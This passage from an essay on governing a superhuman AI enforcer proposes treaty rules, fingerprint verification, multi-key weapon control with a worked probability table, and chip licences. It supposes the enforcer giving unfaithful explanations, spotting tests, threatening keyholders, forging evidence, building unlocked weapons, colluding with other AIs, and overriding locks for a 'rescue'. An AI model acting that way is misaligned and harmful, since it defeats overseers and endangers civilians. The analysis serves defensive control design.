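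In the order's case, the treaty would be the exit agreement. Suppose the order's leaders tell the enforcer to seize the settlement's chips. The enforcer checks the agreement and finds that a seizure requires a tribunal ruling. Since there isn't one, it refuses, without anyone having to threaten it with punishment.

Whether an enforcer acts on a false accusation depends heavily on how the rule is written. If the agreement permits force "when the settlers are running suffering minds", a treaty-following enforcer with a false theory of suffering will attack in good faith. If force is permitted only after a valid ruling from a named tribunal, the enforcer has to check only whether there is such a ruling, which is much simpler, and its opinion about the programs no longer matters.

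*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that technical, legal and political obstacles remain. Interpretation is one of the hardest. An agent could apply the general rules for interpreting treaties, or the parties could write special rules and appoint arbitrators. But each government would prefer an agent that favored it, and a slight bias might be hard to detect. For example, the enforcer might decide that moving the settlers' chips to a "secure location" wasn't a seizure. Before they left, the settlers could test the enforcer on invented disputes, as they could an AI judge, swapping the two sides' roles to see whether its answers changed.

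The enforcer's explanation of its decision might not describe how it decided. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That was an older model in an artificial test, but inspectors would be unwise to clear an enforcer just because its reasoning looked lawful. They would learn more from what it did in realistic trials, if they could keep it from recognising that it was being tested.

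Finally, the settlers would need proof that the enforcer in operation was the one they had tested. Inspectors could compute a short digital fingerprint of the agreed system's files and compare it with the fingerprint of the system in use. A match would show that the files were the same, provided the machine reported its fingerprint accurately. But a second system without the treaty rules could still control some of the weapons. The order could also replace the enforcer after the settlers had left, so any update to the rules about departed groups should require the settlers' consent.

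### Force that needs several keys

Even a well-tested enforcer might fail, so the order could make it physically unable to attack alone. At American missile bases, two officers have to turn their keys together to launch. Cryptography can extend this to more people, for instance by splitting a digital key among three holders so that it takes any two of them to use it. The enforcer's heavy weapons could require such a key, split among the tribunal and two other departed groups.

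The number of approvals required involves a trade-off. Suppose each keyholder would approve a false charge 20% of the time and a true one 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently:

| Approvals needed | False charges that lead to force | True charges that lead to force |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 97% |
| All three | 0.8% | 73% |

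Requiring two of three key holders to agree leads to less action on false charges than relying on a single holder, and it leaves fewer victims without help. Requiring all three nearly eliminates action on false charges but leaves victims without help in more than a quarter of true cases. That might be acceptable for an invasion if the enforcer could still pause suspect programs without the keys.

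These figures depend on the keyholders judging independently. If all three relied on the enforcer's summary of the evidence, they would probably make the same mistakes, and the chance of approving a false charge would stay close to 20% whatever the rule. Curveball's story seemed more convincing in 2003 because several governments repeated it, although it came from one man. Each keyholder should therefore be able to send its own inspectors.

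The settlers shouldn't hold a key that gives them a veto, since a guilty government would always use it. Instead, the settlers could help choose the key holders before leaving. The key holders would need protection from the enforcer, which might threaten them or forge the evidence they see. The enforcer might also build new weapons without locks, so inspectors would have to watch its factories as well as its existing weapons.

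A more ambitious option is for the order to divide its forces among several AI systems from different builders, with none strong enough to defeat the rest. If one attacked a settlement without approval, the others could stop it, so the threat of punishment would be credible again. The drawbacks are serious. The systems might fight one another or agree to divide the settlement among themselves, and they might be slower to rescue minds that really were suffering.

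### Leaving nothing to take

The order could also minimize what the enforcer gains from an unlawful attack. Some property can be made useless to an enforcer that seizes it, which helps when nobody can force the enforcer to return it. Scher and colleagues mention chips that their Executive Council could disable remotely if it couldn't verify how a country was using them. The settlers' chips could similarly stop working unless the tribunal regularly renewed their licence. If the enforcer seized them, the tribunal could let the licence lapse.

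The same lock would give the tribunal power over the settlers' hospitals and water supply, so the machines that run them should be exempt. A superhuman enforcer might also break the lock, or melt the chips down for materials. No one can lock land or sunlight, or take away the satisfaction of removing a rival.

An enforcer with nothing to gain could still attack by mistake. The analysts who misread the aluminium tubes probably had little to gain from a war. If the enforcer sincerely believed that a million minds were in agony, removing the profit would not deter it, and it might see the keyholders' refusal as another obstacle to a rescue. To stop it, the locks would have to withstand an enforcer that thought it had good reasons to break them.
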